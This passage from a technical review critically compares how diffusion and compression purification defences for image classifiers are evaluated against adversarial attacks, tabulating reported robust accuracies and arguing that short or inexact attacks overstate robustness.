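The defence draws new noise each time, so the same input can produce different outputs and gradients. An attacker has to average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). A common test uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. If purification takes 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 400,000 passes through the diffusion model for one image and more than 200 million for 512 images.

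Each gradient also has to pass back through every denoising step, which requires a lot of memory. Researchers have used several shortcuts:

- BPDA can treat the purifier as the identity function.
- The adjoint method reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them, but the gradients are inexact and can make a defence look too robust.
- A surrogate purifier with fewer, longer steps gives a closer approximation.
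- Gradient checkpointing stores some intermediate results and recomputes the others, which gives the exact gradient but takes more time.

Adaptive attacks on these defences take so much computation that many studies use only 512 test images. If a defence classifies about half of them correctly, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a 2-point lead over an older defence is weak evidence of improvement.

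### How the reported robustness fell

DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, is the standard example of a diffusion purifier. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two classifiers, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. The first three rows come from Nguyen and colleagues, who collected them from earlier papers. The last comes from *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used 200 steps, 20 draws and 512 images.

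| Attack on DiffPure | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.45% | – |
| AutoAttack | 63.06% | 66.06% |
| PGD with EOT | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| PGD with EOT, exact gradients | – | 42.20% |

The defence's measured accuracy fell by about 35 points with the smaller classifier and 24 with the larger one, although the defence itself had not changed. Most of the drop came from computing the gradient more accurately, and none of it came from new ideas specific to defeating purification.

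Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that DiffPure's robustness had been overstated, and they proposed a replacement that purifies each image several times. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested the replacement only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure and did not develop an attack for the new defence. The same concern applies to later purifiers. The next table shows results with the smaller classifier.

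| Purifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (2022) | 90.07% | 63.06% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | 90.16% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| NADD (2026) | 90.22% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version (2026) | 93.11% | 75.83% | 62.13% |

For every purifier, AutoAttack gives a score 11 to 17 points higher than PGD with EOT. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, but they still use it to compare their purifier with adversarial training, and their purifier scores higher.

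The choice of attack can change which defence ranks higher. Under AutoAttack, NADD has a robust accuracy of 71.09%, compared with 63.38% for an adversarially trained network of the same size. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network leads by 66.01% to 59.52%. Both scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so each defence should be judged by its lower score, which puts the adversarially trained network ahead by 63.38% to 59.52%. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench is much larger and reaches 73.71%, which is higher than any purifier in the table scores under PGD.

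NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure. At the noise level it uses, an ordinary purifier no longer returns a recognizable picture, so NADD repeatedly corrects the image by pulling it back towards the original input, plus a small random offset. This preserves the content but can also bring back the adversarial perturbation. When the correction continued to the last denoising step, accuracy under attack was close to zero. Stopping it earlier restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used exact gradients where they could, but they left attacks designed for the correction step to future work.

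AMRM-Pure uses a model that hides some patches of an image and predicts them from the others. Attacks disturb the relations between patches, so the predictions get worse. AMRM-Pure adjusts the pixels, within a small limit, so that the model predicts the hidden patches better. The best version uses a diffusion model for these predictions and fine-tunes it to improve classification.

The 62.13% figure may still be too high. In the published algorithm, each adjustment uses only the sign of a gradient, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, as with rounding. Even in an exact gradient, the adjustment therefore counts as a fixed amount added to the image, so the attacker can't use that gradient to learn how the purifier would react to a different change.

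Weaker tests still produce much higher measured accuracy. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an attack of 10 steps with 10 draws each, or 100 gradients, compared with 4,000 in the longer test. The classifier was CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure appeared to keep 85.55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, less than a point below its clean accuracy. MANI-Pure, which adds more noise where it estimates the attack is concentrated, appeared to keep 91.02%.

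The different classifier could account for part of the gap from earlier results, but CLIP's accuracy under the same attack was only 2.15% without purification. BPDA lowered MANI-Pure's accuracy to 88.67%, further than PGD did, although BPDA only approximates the gradient. This is a warning sign, because it means that PGD either used an inaccurate gradient or stopped too early.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet results at 4/255 vary just as much.

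| Defence | Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Reported by Nguyen and colleagues | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim | Reported by Nguyen and colleagues | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| NADD | AutoAttack, 512 images | 76.23% | 44.23% |
| DiffPure with CLIP | PGD, 10 steps and 10 draws, 1,000 images | 71.10% | 43.00% |
| MANI-Pure with CLIP | PGD, 10 steps and 10 draws, 1,000 images | 73.10% | 67.30% |

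Nguyen and colleagues call NADD's 44.23% a record for both purification and adversarial training. Its lead over Lee and Kim's method is 2 points, well within the margin of error for 512 images. The adversarially trained networks that Nguyen and colleagues compare it with date from 2019 to 2021 and reach at most 39.11%, whereas the best model in Bunzel's survey reached 62.12%. NADD's clearest advantage is speed. It purifies an ImageNet image in about 1 second, compared with 47 seconds for the version of Lee and Kim's method that purifies each image eight times.

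Huang and colleagues tested MANI-Pure with the same short attack they used on CIFAR-10, so its 67.30% is a loose upper bound. MANI-Pure would beat the best model in that survey if it kept that score under a longer attack.

### Whether realistic reconstructions protect

Compressing an image and then restoring it is a less computationally demanding form of purification. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attack. JPEG compression seemed to be an effective defence until researchers replaced its non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations and used gradients through them to craft attacks.

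Räber and colleagues asked whether it matters how realistic the restored image looks. Formally, realism is high when the distribution of restored images is close to that of natural images. A realistic image can still be inaccurate, as when a restored tree has natural-looking leaves that differ from those in the original because the model invented the texture. A low-realism model would leave the leaves blurred.

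They compared low-realism and high-realism versions of three learned compression models, Hyperprior, MRIC and CRDR. MRIC and CRDR have a setting that controls realism. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the table shows its accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack on each model.

| Budget | Realism | Hyperprior | MRIC | CRDR | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Low | 0.98% | 26.68% | 16.30% | 5.19% |
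| 4/255 | High | 11.83% | 39.00% | 34.50% | – |
| 8/255 | Low | 0.02% | 12.20% | 8.60% | 0.24% |
| 8/255 | High | 6.65% | 21.10% | 21.18% | – |
| 16/255 | Low | 0.00% | 2.90% | 4.10% | 0.01% |
| 16/255 | High | 1.80% | 6.40% | 7.98% | – |

The high-realism version did better in every comparison. The attacks included PGD through the whole system, BPDA with either the identity function or a second network trained to imitate the compression, and an attack that tried to maximise the difference between the restored image and the input. For models with adjustable realism, the attacker could also take gradients at a different setting from the one the defence used. MRIC was tested only with PGD, so its 39.00% has been tested less thoroughly than CRDR's 34.50%.

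Räber and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. Realistic images contain fewer compression artefacts, which can confuse a classifier even without an attack, and the invented detail may hide what remains of the attacker's change. Only the second effect would be specific to attacks. They conclude that masked gradients do not explain the difference, and they describe realism as an obstacle that future attacks must overcome.

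That claim is more cautious than a claim of robustness, and it fits the evidence. The compression models are deterministic, so the attacker doesn't need to average over random draws, but the attacks used only ten steps by default. DiffPure's scores fell sharply under longer and more exact attacks, and the same could happen here. The advantage of high realism also shrinks as the attack budget grows. With a vision transformer as the classifier, high realism raised CRDR's accuracy from 14.44% to 28.28% at 4/255, but only from 2.16% to 2.46% at 16/255.
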